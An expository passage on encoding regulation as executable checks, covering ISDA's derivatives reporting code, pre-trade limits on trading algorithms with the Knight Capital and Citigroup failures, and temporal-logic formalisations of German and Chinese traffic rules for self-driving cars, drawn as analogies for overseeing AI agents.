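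First, the committee has to agree on what "notional amount" means for a share option. If Bank A multiplied the number of shares by the $50 option price and Bank B used the $60 market price, they would report $500,000 and $600,000 for the same trade. Suppose the committee chooses the option price.

Next, each bank has to map its own records to the CDM. Bank A may call the option's strike price `K` and Bank B may call it `exercise_px`, but both have to supply it as the same item in the model. If Bank B records 100 contracts of 100 shares each, it also has to convert that quantity to 10,000 shares.

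The shared code can then calculate the field. ISDA's *OSC Consultation* (2026), a letter to the Ontario Securities Commission (OSC), explains that each coded instruction has some logic and a reference to the rule, guidance or industry practice behind it. In pseudocode:

```
field:      notional_amount
reference:  reporting rule, field definition; committee's interpretation
logic:      if product(trade) is a share option:
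                option_price(trade) × number_of_shares(trade)
```

The program puts 500,000 in the field, checks the completed report against built-in validation rules, and writes it in the format the regulator requires. The bank's own system then sends the report to the trade repository, which accepts or rejects it. Developers can test the logic by entering a sample trade and checking the resulting report. In October 2026, ISDA launched a tool that shows why the code fills in a field as it does. The tool links coding decisions to regulatory requirements and industry discussions (Srinivasan, 2026, *ISDA launches AI-driven DRR traceability tool*).

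A bank can also keep its old program and check it against ISDA's code by running both on the same trades and investigating any differences. This is similar to comparing independent encodings of a statute, except that the firms have agreed in advance which answer to treat as the benchmark.

### Coverage and adoption

ISDA launched the code in November 2022, just before new US reporting rules took effect. By June 2026 it covered nine sets of rules: two from US regulators and one each from the EU, the UK, Canada, Japan, Australia, Singapore and Hong Kong. ISDA has promised to support 14 sets across nine jurisdictions, adding Swiss rules and more from the EU and the UK.

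Far fewer firms use the code than could. In November 2025, ISDA (2025) and the consultancy Capgemini counted four live users (JP Morgan, BNP Paribas, Japan Securities Clearing Corporation and Banque Pictet) and 15 firms running trials. The investment bank Natixis CIB has since put the code into production, according to Mondo Visione's *Natixis CIB Adopts ISDA’s Digital Regulatory Reporting Solution* (2026). The London Stock Exchange Group has built it into a platform for processing trades, which may bring in firms that don't want to install the code themselves. Jheeta (2026) writes in *The CDM is useful, so why aren’t more people using it?* that getting firms to adopt the underlying data model has been difficult since it began, but that its contributors are now more optimistic, partly because of AI.

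The firms that do use the code report good results. One reused 92% of its existing code when it added the Canadian rules, and some said their ongoing costs had fallen by up to 50%. One bank said the repository accepted all of its Singapore reports around launch, and another had 98.2% accepted under the EU rules. These figures come from interviews with early adopters, which ISDA published to promote its product, so they probably overstate what a typical firm would get. Acceptance is also a weak measure of accuracy, because a repository could accept a report of $600,000 in the option example if the number was in the right format.

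The main obstacle seems to be data. Firms took 12 to 21 months to implement the code, and their main expenses included training staff in the CDM and mapping their own records to it. In ISDA's outline of a three-month trial, mapping takes about eight weeks. Adding another country's rules typically took less than three months, mostly for testing. Shared data definitions appear to have taken at least as much work as the rules' logic in both the UK and ISDA projects, though nobody seems to have measured the split exactly.

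Shops using AI agents would probably also need a common way to describe a marketing message, a customer and a consent record before a regulator could run one marketing-consent rule on every shop's agent. The UK estimates suggest each shop would have to do most of the data preparation itself, even if the regulator supplied the code for free.

### Ontario and South Africa

ISDA's code normally represents what firms think a regulator wants, but in Canada the Ontario Securities Commission (OSC) is helping to check it. The OSC and ISDA are reviewing the code for the technical manual that Canadian regulators use to set the format and permitted values of each reported field. They also plan to code the manual's 2026 updates together, in time for testing to start in mid-April 2027. The regulator's involvement should catch cases where the whole industry has agreed on the wrong reading, which comparing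 firms' readings could not reveal.

The OSC is separately considering a machine-readable dataset of its securities rules. Software could use it to search the rules and follow cross-references, but couldn't necessarily run the rules. In its letter, ISDA urged the OSC to publish its derivatives reporting requirements as executable code too, and asked which version would prevail if the code and the ordinary text conflicted.

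Strate, the only trade repository licensed for derivatives reporting in South Africa, plans to publish the reporting rules as code before reporting starts there, which ISDA says will be a first. Firms will not have to use the code. The timing makes sense given the UK estimates, because firms must build something for the new rules anyway. The UK team also pointed out that amending a published regulation is slow, so a regulator that writes the code and the text together can correct problems in the text itself. South Africa will get this benefit only if its regulators are willing to change the rules when the coders find a problem.

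### Reports and conduct

ISDA's code determines how to report a trade, but firms still have to decide which trades to report. All the firms interviewed in 2025 had to write their own logic to determine which companies, products and jurisdictions the rules covered. If a bank wrongly decides that a trade is outside the rules, the shared code never runs on it, and every report the bank does send can still be correct. A shop could make the same mistake by classifying a promotional email as a service notice, and then nothing would check for consent.

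The code also can't check whether a trade was honest or prudent. A trader who manipulates a market can still report each trade accurately. The UK mortgage check comes closer to regulating conduct, since it tests whether a lender stayed within a limit on risky loans. But it runs after the lender has made the loans, and it relies on the lender's own record of what borrowers earn. Automatic limits on trading orders, by contrast, apply before an order reaches the market.

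## Automatic limits on trading algorithms

For more than a decade, financial regulators have constrained trading algorithms they didn't write by requiring an automatic check on each order before it reaches the market. These pre-trade controls reject any order that exceeds preset limits. They are probably the closest precedent for regulating AI agents, because they work without anyone knowing why the algorithm generated an order.

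### What the US and EU rules require

In the 2000s, many US brokers let customers such as hedge funds send orders to an exchange under the broker's identification code. Some brokers did not check these orders first, an arrangement known as naked access. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) banned it in 2010 with Rule 15c3-5, usually called the market access rule. The SEC's *Risk management controls for brokers or dealers with market access* (2010) illustrates the danger with an algorithm that sends 1,000 orders a second, each for 300 shares at $20. If it malfunctions and nobody notices for two minutes, it sends 120,000 orders worth $720 million.

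The rule requires brokers to have controls "reasonably designed" to reject orders that would take a customer over its credit limit or the broker over its capital limit, orders whose price or size suggests a mistake, and apparent duplicates. The broker must count orders toward the limits when it sends them, not when they are filled, although it may discount orders that are unlikely to be filled. It must also have direct and exclusive control of the checks. It can buy the software from an independent vendor but not from the customer, which, the SEC wrote, would in effect be policing itself. Every year the broker must review the controls, and its chief executive must certify that they comply.

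The EU's version is a technical standard known as RTS 6, which the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017) sets out. It is more specific about the controls a firm needs:

- Price collars, which block orders priced outside a set range.
- A maximum value and a maximum number of shares for each order.
- A maximum number of messages, which covers new orders, changes and cancellations.
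- A throttle that switches a strategy off after a set number of repeated executions, until a designated employee switches it back on.
- A kill function that can immediately cancel any or all of the firm's unexecuted orders.

Firms must also test algorithms away from the live market before using them, and monitor them in real time with alerts that arrive within five seconds. Once a year they must assess their own compliance and check that their systems can handle twice the highest volume of the previous six months. A separate standard, reproduced in the FCA's *Article 20 Pre-trade and post-trade controls*, requires trading venues to run their own price collars and order limits. An order therefore normally passes through checks at both the firm and the venue.

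### One order through the checks

Suppose a firm's algorithm tries to buy 15,000 shares at €20.40 when the last trade was at €20. The limits below are invented but plausible.

| Check | Firm's limit | This order | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price collar | Within 5% of the last price (€19 to €21) | €20.40 | Pass |
| Maximum volume | 20,000 shares | 15,000 shares | Pass |
| Maximum value | €500,000 | €306,000 | Pass |
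| Message limit | 50 a second | 12 in the past second | Pass |
| Total exposure | €10 million | €9.8 million already committed, plus €306,000 | Block |

The control blocks the order because of the orders that came before it, not because anything is wrong with the order itself. If the firm still wants to send it, RTS 6 requires the risk management department to verify the exception and a designated person to authorise it. The exception can cover only that trade, and only in exceptional circumstances.

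Checks on an order's price, value and volume catch different mistakes. The SEC gives the example of someone who means to buy 2,000 shares at $2 but enters an order for 2 shares at $2,000. Only the price check catches this mistake, because a value limit treats both $4,000 orders the same and two shares won't exceed a volume limit.

All of these checks use data the firm already has, namely the order, the market price and some running totals. The FIX Trading Community, which maintains a messaging standard for trading systems, has also given the price and value checks in RTS 6 their own numeric codes.

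Market manipulation is harder to catch this way because a manipulative order can look ordinary by itself. RTS 6 relies mainly on surveillance software that flags suspicious patterns by the next trading day, and staff then investigate the alerts.

### Who sets the limits

The law requires the limits but mostly lets firms choose the values. RTS 6 requires firms to stop orders of "uncommonly large" value or size, and the US rule requires "appropriate" thresholds. The SEC rejected a one-size-fits-all model, which seems right, since an order that is routine for a large bank could bankrupt a small trading firm.

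The SEC restricts how a firm applies the credit limit it sets for a customer. For example, a broker that gives a customer $1 million of credit across five exchanges can set a separate limit of $200,000 at each one. If the customer uses less than that at one exchange, the broker can't raise the limit at another, since each check covers only one exchange.

In effect, the law states a standard and each firm turns it into a rule that a computer can check. A program can check that every order stayed within the firm's limit, but not whether the limit was appropriate. If a firm sets its maximum ten times too high, its logs will show perfect compliance until something goes wrong. A regulator could find the problem earlier by inspecting the firm, but only with staff who understand the business well enough to dispute the limit.

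### Knight Capital

On 1 August 2012, Knight Capital, a broker involved in about a tenth of all trading in listed US shares, lost over $460 million on trades it made in 45 minutes. The market access rule had been in force for about a year.

Knight used a program called a router to split each large "parent" order into small "child" orders and send them to the market. According to the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), Knight installed new router code in late July, but a technician missed one of its eight servers. That server still held code that Knight had stopped using in 2003. The new code reused a flag that had once activated the old code, so orders with the flag worked properly on seven servers but started the old program on the eighth.

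The old program had originally counted the shares it traded and stopped when it had filled the parent order. Knight had moved the counting function in 2005 without retesting the program, so it no longer stopped. It sent millions of child orders in response to 212 customer orders, which produced 4 million trades in 397 million shares.

These trades averaged only about 100 shares, so a limit on the size of single orders would probably have let nearly all of them through. A limit on the running total would have worked. Knight had something close to that, a $2 million limit on the account where the unexplained trades piled up, but had not connected it to anything that could stop orders. By the end, the firm had bought about $3.5 billion of some shares and sold about $3.15 billion of others.

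Its other safeguards did no better:

- A cap kept orders within 9.5% of the market price, but it didn't apply to orders that arrived before the market opened for the opening auction, as the 212 had.
- The main monitoring screen showed positions but not the limits on them, and relied on a person to notice a problem.
- An internal system sent staff 97 emails about the error before the market opened. Knight hadn't designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them.
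- While trying to fix the fault, staff removed the new code from the seven healthy servers, which started the old program there too.

The SEC found that Knight had several controls before the router but inadequate ones between the router and the market. A check on an AI agent likewise needs to come after the last piece of software that can change or repeat the action. If a shop checks its agent's refund request only before passing it to the payment software, that software could still issue the refund 500 times.

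Knight's compliance department had assessed the firm's controls in 2011 and concluded that they satisfied the rule. The assessment mostly listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked as intended, without considering what would happen if the router malfunctioned. The chief executive then signed a certificate saying that Knight had "processes" to comply, when the rule required him to certify that the controls did comply. The SEC accepted that this was a drafting error but still treated it as a violation. Knight agreed to pay $12 million in what the SEC (2013) called its first enforcement action under the rule.

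### The 2022 crash and the European review

On 2 May 2022, a trader at Citigroup's London subsidiary meant to sell $58 million of shares but accidentally created an order to sell $444 billion. The FCA says the bank's controls blocked $255 billion of the order, but the remaining $189 billion, over 3,000 times what the trader intended, went to an algorithm designed to sell it in portions over the rest of the day.

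The algorithm sold $1.4 billion of shares, which briefly crashed European markets, particularly the Nordic ones. The error went unnoticed for 15 minutes and cost the bank $48 million, according to Fortune (2024). The news site Nordot quoted a criticism of "the absence of certain preventive hard blocks". The FCA fined the subsidiary about £27.8 million. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which supervises UK banks, fined it another £33.9 million for breaching rules that included its requirement for effective controls on algorithmic trading (PRA, *Final Notice*, 2024).

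In 2024 the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) and national regulators followed up the crash by reviewing pre-trade controls across the EU. They found that most firms had these controls, but that their implementation and governance were "often divergent and not always robust". In response, ESMA's *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU*, published on 26 February 2026, gives detailed but non-binding guidance.

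ESMA separates hard blocks, which are mandatory, from soft blocks, which warn a trader but allow them to continue. A block that a trader or trading desk can override doesn't count as hard. Traders must also be unable to avoid a hard block by splitting a large order into smaller ones. Firms should therefore check the original (parent) order, each smaller (child) order and the running total of the child orders, partly to catch an algorithm stuck in a loop. The Knight failure would have triggered the check on the running total almost immediately.

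Firms still choose their own limits. ESMA expects them to document their reasoning with quantitative data, involve risk and compliance staff as well as traders, and record how often each control is triggered. A supervisor could examine these records before an accident. For example, a limit that has never blocked anything might be too high, or the firm might just be careful.

Under ESMA's guidance, a firm that uses another company's algorithm remains "fully and solely responsible" for complying with the rules. It should help set the limits itself and be able to suspend the algorithm without the supplier's consent. A firm that lacks direct control over a supplier's system can rely on contractual promises for some technical requirements, but it stays responsible if the supplier breaks them. The law firm CMS, in its *ESMA Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU*, finds it unclear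 how the guidance would work when one firm's algorithm generates an order and another firm executes it. Responsibility for an AI agent could be similarly unclear when the model, the agent and the shop belong to different companies.

RTS 6 doesn't mention AI, but ESMA recommends that firms consider it in their annual self-assessments and account for the risks of AI-generated trading signals when designing controls. It suggests retesting after a machine-learning component is retrained, and warns that many small adjustments can add up to a major untested change. It also says that algorithms should be explainable, because compliance staff must understand in general how they work. CMS points out that many AI tools may not be explainable. A price collar doesn't require explainability, because it blocks a €30 order for a €20 share whether the order came from a person, a simple formula or a neural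 network.

### Proving that a trading venue is fair

Pre-trade controls check only the orders that arrive, whereas formal verification proves mathematically that a model of a system meets its specification in every case the model covers.

Around the time of the Knight failure, Grant Passmore was researching the safety of autopilot software and Denis Ignatovich was running a trading desk. In the interview *Mathematically Verifying Algorithms*, they recall seeing a connection between the two fields. They founded a company that sells a verification tool called Imandra, so they have a commercial interest in their results.

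Imandra's best-known example is a dark pool run by the bank UBS. A dark pool is a private trading venue that matches buyers and sellers without displaying their orders to the public. In 2015 UBS paid about $14 million to settle SEC allegations about how it had designed, marketed and run the venue. Imandra then turned the description of the venue that UBS had filed with the SEC that June into an executable model. Imandra's *AI Case Study* covers several properties, including whether the venue could use prices in fractions of a cent, whether it respected restrictions on which orders could trade with each other, and whether it ranked orders consistently.

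The ranking was inconsistent. The published model from Imandra shows that the rules in the filing were not transitive, which means that order A could rank ahead of B, and B ahead of C, without A ranking ahead of C. A made-up rule shows how this can happen. Suppose a venue ranks buy orders by price, but treats prices within one cent of each other as equal and then puts the larger order first:

| Order | Price | Shares |
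|---|---|---|
| A | $10.00 | 300 |
| B | $10.01 | 200 |
| C | $10.02 | 100 |

Order A beats order B on size, and B beats order C on size, but C beats A on price because their prices are two cents apart. Whichever order the venue fills first, its rule ranks another one higher. The outcome might depend on something the rule doesn't mention, such as the sequence in which the software compares the orders. Someone could easily read the rule several times without noticing this problem, but a verification tool can search for three orders that expose it.

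This result holds for the model, but it doesn't show that UBS's software ever ranked orders inconsistently. The analysis used only public documents, and the filing may have described the software badly. The investor group Healthy Markets Association complained in *Regulation of NMS Stock Alternative Trading Systems* (2016) that the SEC had given little guidance on what these filings should contain, so operators had largely decided for themselves. Likewise, if the model had passed every test, the proof that the described venue is fair would not apply to a live system that works differently.

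*Formal Verification of Financial Infrastructure with Imandra* (Passmore, 2024) treats the design and the production system as separate and proposes testing and auditing to connect them. In comments about another venue, IEX, Imandra suggested running the model on each day's real trading data and reporting any differences to the SEC. If the data were complete, this would be good evidence about the situations that came up that day, but it would not extend the proof to the live system.

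Passmore cites Knight's loss as one reason to use formal verification, but a proof that Knight's new code was correct would not have helped, because the server that caused the loss wasn't running that code. A daily comparison would have found the fault several hours after Knight had lost the money, so only a comparison made while the router was running could have stopped the loss.

### The dispute over source code

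A regulator who doesn't trust a firm's description of its software could ask for the software itself. In 2015, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates US futures and some other derivatives, proposed a rule called Regulation Automated Trading. It would have required many algorithmic traders to keep their source code in a repository and let the CFTC and the Justice Department inspect it without a subpoena. Supporters thought that after a market disruption, investigators would need the code to work out what had happened.

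Trading firms objected that their source code contained their strategies and was among their most valuable property. A leak from the CFTC or a hack could give it to competitors. They also wanted to keep the subpoena process because it gives a firm a chance to contest a demand before handing anything over. J. Christopher Giancarlo, a CFTC commissioner who later became chairman, made similar arguments. In 2016 the CFTC offered a compromise requiring the commissioners to approve each request, but this still bypassed the subpoena process, and the opposition continued.

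The objections were more to routine access than to access itself, since the CFTC could already get source code with a subpoena. Routine access may not have achieved much either. Source code doesn't show which version is running on which server, or what settings and data it is using, and details like these mattered at Knight. A regulator would probably learn even less from an AI agent's source code, because most of the agent's behaviour comes from its model.

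The CFTC withdrew the proposal in 2020. Later that year it adopted principles that require exchanges to apply pre-trade controls to all electronic orders, whatever software produced them.

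## Traffic rules written in logic for self-driving cars

Traffic rules are usually harder to check than a price collar, which compares one order with one number. They concern what several vehicles do over several seconds, and they use phrases like "sufficient distance" that human drivers are expected to understand. Since about 2015, researchers, many of them at the Technical University of Munich, have been rewriting these rules as logical formulas that a program can test against a recording of a drive.

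### Turning a driving rule into a formula

Section 4(1) of Germany's road traffic regulations (StVO) requires drivers to stay far enough behind the vehicle in front to stop safely even if it brakes suddenly. *Formalising and Monitoring Traffic Rules for Autonomous Vehicles in Isabelle/HOL* (Rizaldi, Keinholz and colleagues, 2017) translates such rules into logic in two steps. The first, codification, expresses the rule's logical structure and leaves difficult terms as named predicates such as `safe_distance`, which are either true or false. The second, concretisation, defines each predicate using positions, speeds and accelerations.

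Codification uses temporal logic, a formal language for conditions about order and time. Its main operators are:

- G(p), "always": p holds now and at every later moment.
- F(p), "eventually": p holds at some later moment.
- P(p), "previously": p held at the moment before this one.
- O(p), "once": p held at some earlier moment.

The simplest version, linear temporal logic, cannot express a duration. Metric temporal logic adds time limits, so O[0,3](p) means that p was true at some moment in the last three seconds.

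A first attempt at the German rule, with an arrow for "implies", is:

```
G( same_lane(car, other) and in_front(other, car)
   → safe_distance(car, other) )
```

This has an obvious flaw. If another driver squeezes into the gap, the car behind immediately breaks the rule without having done anything wrong. Maierhofer, Rettinger and colleagues, in *Formalization of Interstate Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic*, deal with this by adding an exception:

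```
G( same_lane(car, other) and in_front(other, car)
   and not O[0,tc]( cut_in(other, car) and P(not cut_in(other, car)) )
   → safe_distance(car, other) )
```

The new line finds the moment when a cut-in began, because `cut_in` is true then and was false just before. If the cut-in began within the last tc seconds, the rule doesn't apply yet, so the car has tc seconds to restore the gap. The StVO has no such grace period. It only requires drivers to keep the distance "as a rule", which allows exceptions but doesn't list them.

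### Calculating a safe distance

The formula still needs a definition of `safe_distance`. A car that brakes at a constant rate b from speed v takes v/b seconds to stop. Its average speed while braking is v/2, so it travels v²/(2b). Before that, it travels v × t during the driver's reaction time t. If the vehicle in front is moving at speed w and brakes at rate c, it travels w²/(2c) before it stops. The car behind therefore needs a gap of more than

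v × t + v²/(2b) − w²/(2c)

Suppose both cars are travelling at 30 m/s (108 km/h). The car behind can brake at 8 m/s² and the one in front at 10.5 m/s², so their braking distances are 56.3 m and 42.9 m, a difference of 13.4 m. With a reaction time of one second, which is plausible for a person, the car behind travels another 30 m before braking and needs a gap of about 43 m. An automated system that reacts in 0.3 seconds travels only 9 m before braking and needs a gap of about 22 m.

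| Reaction time | Braking, car behind | Braking, car in front | Safe distance at 30 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 s | 8 m/s² | 10.5 m/s² | 43 m |
| 0.3 s | 8 m/s² | 10.5 m/s² | 22 m |
| 1 s | 8 m/s² | 8 m/s² | 30 m |
| 0.3 s | 8 m/s² | 8 m/s² | 9 m |

The statute gives none of these parameters, so whoever chooses them largely decides what the rule means. *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (Manas, Keser and Knoll, 2025) mentions a German rule of thumb that the distance in metres should be half the speedometer reading. At this speed that is 54 m, longer than the distance in any row of the table.

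The formula also misses some collisions because it only compares where the two vehicles stop. Suppose a car with almost no reaction delay follows a lorry. The car is travelling at 30 m/s and can brake at 8 m/s², while the lorry is travelling at 20 m/s and brakes at 3 m/s². The lorry needs about 10 m more than the car to stop, so the formula allows any distance between them. But the car takes two seconds to slow to the lorry's speed, and in that time it gains 10 m on the lorry. If it started 5 m behind, it hits the lorry while both are still moving.

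Rizaldi and colleagues handle this by working through five cases. They used Isabelle, a program that checks mathematical proofs, to prove that their checker accepts a gap exactly when the two vehicles would not collide under the assumed reaction time and braking rates. The proof cannot show that 8 m/s² is the right braking rate for a car with worn tyres on a wet road.

### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety and IEEE 2846

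In 2017 Shai Shalev-Shwartz, Shaked Shammah and Amnon Shashua of Mobileye, a company that makes driver-assistance systems, published a similar model called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). RSS calculates the safe distance in the same way but with more pessimistic assumptions. It assumes that the car behind may accelerate throughout its reaction time and then brake only as hard as it has committed to, while the vehicle in front brakes as hard as it can. If the car in the first row of the table could accelerate at 3 m/s² during its one-second delay, the safe distance would rise from 43 m to about 57 m.

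RSS also defines a safe sideways distance, gives rules for right of way and blocked views, and specifies how a car must respond once a situation becomes dangerous. Under the model's own definition of fault, a car that follows all these rules does not cause an accident, although it can still be in one that somebody else causes. Maierhofer, Moosbrugger and Althoff point out in *Formalization of Intersection Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic* that RSS has no legal basis, because its rules don't come from national law.

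IEEE 2846, which the engineering association IEEE published in 2022, is a standard for models of this kind in general. It lists the assumptions about other road users that a safety model must include, such as how hard the vehicle in front might brake, but it doesn't set their values. Two manufacturers could follow the standard and still keep quite different distances from other vehicles. Trading firms have similar freedom when they set their own order limits.

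### From one rule to a traffic code

The Munich researchers began with following distance and overtaking. One German rule says that a driver who has overtaken must return to the right-hand lane as soon as possible. Rizaldi and colleagues wrote this as

```
G( merging ↔ safe_to_return )
```

The double arrow means the car must start to return exactly when it is safe. They tested the overtaking rules on a simulated manoeuvre by an automated driving controller. The manoeuvre passed all of them except this one, because the car did not move back the instant it could. With a single arrow from `merging` to `safe_to_return`, it passed. But a car that stays in the left lane forever also satisfies the weaker formula, since it never merges. A version with a time limit would fix this but would add another number that isn't in the law.

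Esterle, Gressenbuch and Knoll (2020), in *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability*, covered more of the rules for dual carriageways. They write each rule as G(premise → conclusion) and put its exceptions into the premise. For example, the ban on passing on the right doesn't apply in dense traffic, which they define as eight or more vehicles within 20 m. They took some definitions from court decisions. Under one ruling, passing a vehicle counts as overtaking even without a change of lane, whereas Rizaldi and colleagues had required a lane change, a pass and a return. Under another, a lorry must be at least 10 km/h faster than the vehicle it overtakes. They applied this minimum to cars because they had no other figure.

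They also found an apparent contradiction in the StVO. Traffic on a motorway has right of way over traffic joining it, but where a lane ends, drivers must merge alternately. The regulations don't specify that the second rule is an exception to the first.

Maierhofer, Rettinger and colleagues formalised nine rules for German motorways, using the StVO, the Vienna Convention on Road Traffic (the treaty behind many national traffic laws), court decisions and advice from lawyers. Before writing each formula, they wrote a precise version of the rule in ordinary language for lawyers to check. The researchers argue that traffic law is vague partly because courts have to decide cases with little evidence, and that automated vehicles make precision possible because they record what happens around them. This seems right for distances and speeds, but less convincing for rules that are vague because nobody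 could list every situation in advance.

Their later work on intersections determines right of way by comparing numbers. A stop sign scores 1, a give-way sign 2, an unsigned road 3 and, in the simplest case, a priority road 5. The vehicle with the higher score goes first. The scheme assumes a clear view in every direction, no pedestrians, no cyclists and no police officer directing traffic.

### Running the rules on human drivers

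Researchers have tested these formulas on recordings of ordinary traffic, partly to find mistakes in the formulas themselves. In *A Formally Verified Checker of the Safe Distance Traffic Rules*, Rizaldi, Immler and Althoff used 45 minutes of data from a Los Angeles highway and assumed a reaction time of zero. Esterle and colleagues used recordings of merging traffic in Germany and China and assumed a reaction time of one second.

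Yu, Zhao and colleagues report the largest of these tests in *Online legal driving behavior monitoring for self-driving vehicles* (*Nature Communications*, 2024). They chose six articles of Chinese traffic law and ran a monitor on about 54,000 vehicle tracks from four highways and 31,000 from four city intersections.

| Test | Rule | Sample | Violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rizaldi and colleagues | Safe distance, no reaction time | 3.9 million data points | 0.26% |
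| Esterle and colleagues | Safe distance, one-second reaction time | German and Chinese merges | About 8% of the time in Germany, 4% in China |
| Esterle and colleagues | Safe distance to the car behind when changing lane | Same recordings | About 25% of lane changes |
| Yu and colleagues | Speed, mainly the minimum speed | 18,953 cases | 95.06% |
| Yu and colleagues | At least 50 m to the vehicle in front | 18,261 cases | 84.46% |
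| Yu and colleagues | Not impeding others when changing lane | 3,729 cases | 19.25% |
| Yu and colleagues | Traffic lights | 12,994 cases | 9.91% |
| Yu and colleagues | Giving way when turning | 5,467 cases | 1.85% |

The rates are not directly comparable because the roads and units differ, but Esterle and colleagues attribute their higher rate of distance violations to the reaction time, which the earlier test left out.

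The Chinese distance rule needs no interpretation because it sets a fixed distance of 50 m, but most drivers broke it, which Yu and colleagues blame on congestion. One car in their data was travelling at 55.5 km/h, 19.7 m behind the next. If the car in front was moving at the same speed, the stopping formula with the assumptions in the first row of the earlier table would require only 19 m, so the car would pass the German test and fail the Chinese one. A fixed number is easy to check, but it can be badly wrong in conditions its drafters didn't anticipate. Esterle and colleagues suggest that a violation rate near 100% probably indicates a mistake in the formalisation. Here, though, the formula seems to match the text of the rule, which is poorly suited to a congested highway.

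Yu and colleagues set thresholds for vague rules from how people drive. For example, a driver changing lanes must not "impede" others. To make this measurable, Yu and colleagues checked whether the car behind in the new lane braked by more than 0.7 m/s² or swerved, and whether the gap was safe under RSS. From 767 lane changes, they derived a minimum gap that depends on the difference in speed. It is 13.6 m if both cars are travelling at the same speed, and about 48 m if the car behind is 10 m/s faster.

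Drivers vary so much that no dividing line cleanly separates good lane changes from bad ones. The line that Yu and colleagues chose flags 160 acceptable lane changes as bad, a false-positive rate of 24%, and misses 8 bad ones. That rate is hard to reconcile with their view that a monitor for government enforcement should avoid false accusations. It might be acceptable for choosing which recordings a person should review.

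### When rules conflict

Suppose a van has broken down in a narrow street with a solid center line. A self-driving car can't get past without crossing the line, and if it waits, it blocks the road. A program that treats every traffic rule as absolute has no acceptable option.

One solution is to rank the rules and choose the manoeuvre that violates them least, which researchers call minimum-violation planning. This requires a measure of how badly a manoeuvre breaks each rule. Signal temporal logic provides one by returning a number instead of true or false. For example, a car 40 m behind another when the rule requires 43 m would score −3.

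Halder, Kiltz and colleagues (2026), in *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic*, compare manoeuvres in the way a dictionary orders words. The highest-ranked rule decides, and a lower one matters only if there is a tie. To make this fast, they round each violation and pack the results into a single number, with the most important rule in the leading digits. In this invented version of the van example, the lowest score wins:

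| Manoeuvre | Collision | Blocking the road | Crossing the line | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squeeze past inside the lane and hit the van | 1 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Wait behind the van | 0 | 1 | 0 | 010 |
| Cross the line and stay there | 0 | 0 | 9 | 009 |
| Cross the line briefly and return | 0 | 0 | 3 | 003 |

The car crosses the solid line briefly and returns. But if the solid-line rule ranked above the rule against blocking the road, waiting would score 001 and crossing briefly would score 030, so the car would wait. The ranking of the rules therefore determines the answer to a legal question, and traffic codes rarely contain a complete ranking.

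A common alternative is to give each rule a weight and add up the violations. Halder and colleagues object that good weights depend heavily on the situation and take a lot of tuning. Many small violations can also add up to more than a serious one, so a long enough stretch on the wrong side of the line could count as worse than a collision.

Rulebooks, proposed by Andrea Censi and others, are more flexible because they don't have to rank every pair of rules. In their example, ethical rules, such as not harming pedestrians, rank above traffic law, which ranks above local customs. But if two rules aren't ranked against each other, the planner may have no way to choose between several manoeuvres.

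The other solution is to write the exception into the rule. Manas and colleagues describe a system with a basic rule against crossing a solid line and an exception for passing a stalled vehicle "with caution", a phrase that also needs a definition. A ranking can produce the same manoeuvre, but only as the least bad violation, which the driver or manufacturer may still have to justify. Under an exception, nobody has broken the rule. Exceptions are clearer for a regulator, but Halder and colleagues consider it often intractable to list every combination of conflicting rules in advance.

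### Planners that check themselves

Many of these formulas are now used in experimental driving software as well as on recordings. *SANDRA* (Lin, Illing and Althoff, 2025) describes a system in which a language model reads a description of the traffic and proposes a ranked list of actions, such as slowing down and staying in the lane. The software turns each action into a temporal-logic formula and combines it with the traffic rules. It then calculates a region that contains every position the car could reach while satisfying the combined formula and avoiding other vehicles. If that region is empty at any point in the planning period, the car cannot carry out the action within the rules, and the software tries the next one. If every action fails, or the model doesn't answer in time, the car follows a fail-safe plan.

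Like a pre-trade control, the check doesn't depend on the model's reasons, so this is probably the closest driving research comes to checking an AI agent's tool calls. But Lin and colleagues note that the guarantee depends on accurate predictions of what other road users will do. They also promise legal compliance only "where possible".

Manas and colleagues find that most research covers only part of a traffic code, typically the rules for highways or simple intersections, and that encoding even one country's whole code and keeping it up to date remains daunting. They also report that systems in which a language model interprets the law directly cannot yet be formally verified.

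### Sensors, omissions and vague words

The result of checking a formula can only be as accurate as the data used. In the Los Angeles test, Rizaldi and colleagues also ran a version of their checker that allows for measurement error. As they increased the assumed error, the share of situations that the checker could prove safe fell from 99.05% to 90.92%. The checker couldn't determine whether the rest were violations, so an enforcement system would need a policy for these cases.

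Missing data are worse than inaccurate data. The safe-distance rule has the form "if there is a vehicle in front, keep your distance". If the car's sensors miss the vehicle, the "if" part is false and the rule counts as satisfied, so the log records compliance even when the car is too close. The monitor that Yu and colleagues installed in a real vehicle gets its information from the vehicle's own driving system, so it would miss any vehicle that system missed. Their highway recordings were aerial and showed the whole road, so the monitor's results on them may be better than a car could achieve.

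Omitting an exception causes the opposite error. A checker that doesn't recognise a police officer's signals would report a driver for going through a red light on the officer's instructions, and the report would look as certain as a correct one.

Words about hindering other people are probably the hardest to formalise. The StVO forbids road users to hinder others more than is unavoidable in the circumstances. Whether a hindrance was avoidable depends on what else the driver could have done, which a recording doesn't directly show, so researchers have substituted things they can measure. Rizaldi, Keinholz and colleagues interpret a ban on obstructing an overtaken vehicle as a duty to keep a safe distance from it, while Yu and colleagues look for braking or swerving. The results can differ, because a driver might brake out of nervousness when the gap is safe, or not react when it is dangerously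 small.

A project described in *Proceedings of the International Workshop on Methodologies for Translating Legal Norms* (2023) handles vague terms more honestly. A team working with a car manufacturer, a law firm and a software company formalised 111 StVO rules for highway driving and wrote two versions of each. One version detects only clear compliance, and the other detects only clear violations. For the safe-distance rule at 30 m/s, a regulator might treat anything above 54 m as compliant and anything below 9 m as a violation. If a car were 30 m behind another, neither version would give a verdict and a person would have to decide.

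## How regulators approve and penalise self-driving cars

Regulators have written a few driving rules into law as formulas, mostly for keeping a distance and changing lanes on motorways. For cars with no driver, they have relied mainly on experts to judge the manufacturer's evidence, and on the power to restrict the cars later if that judgment proves wrong.

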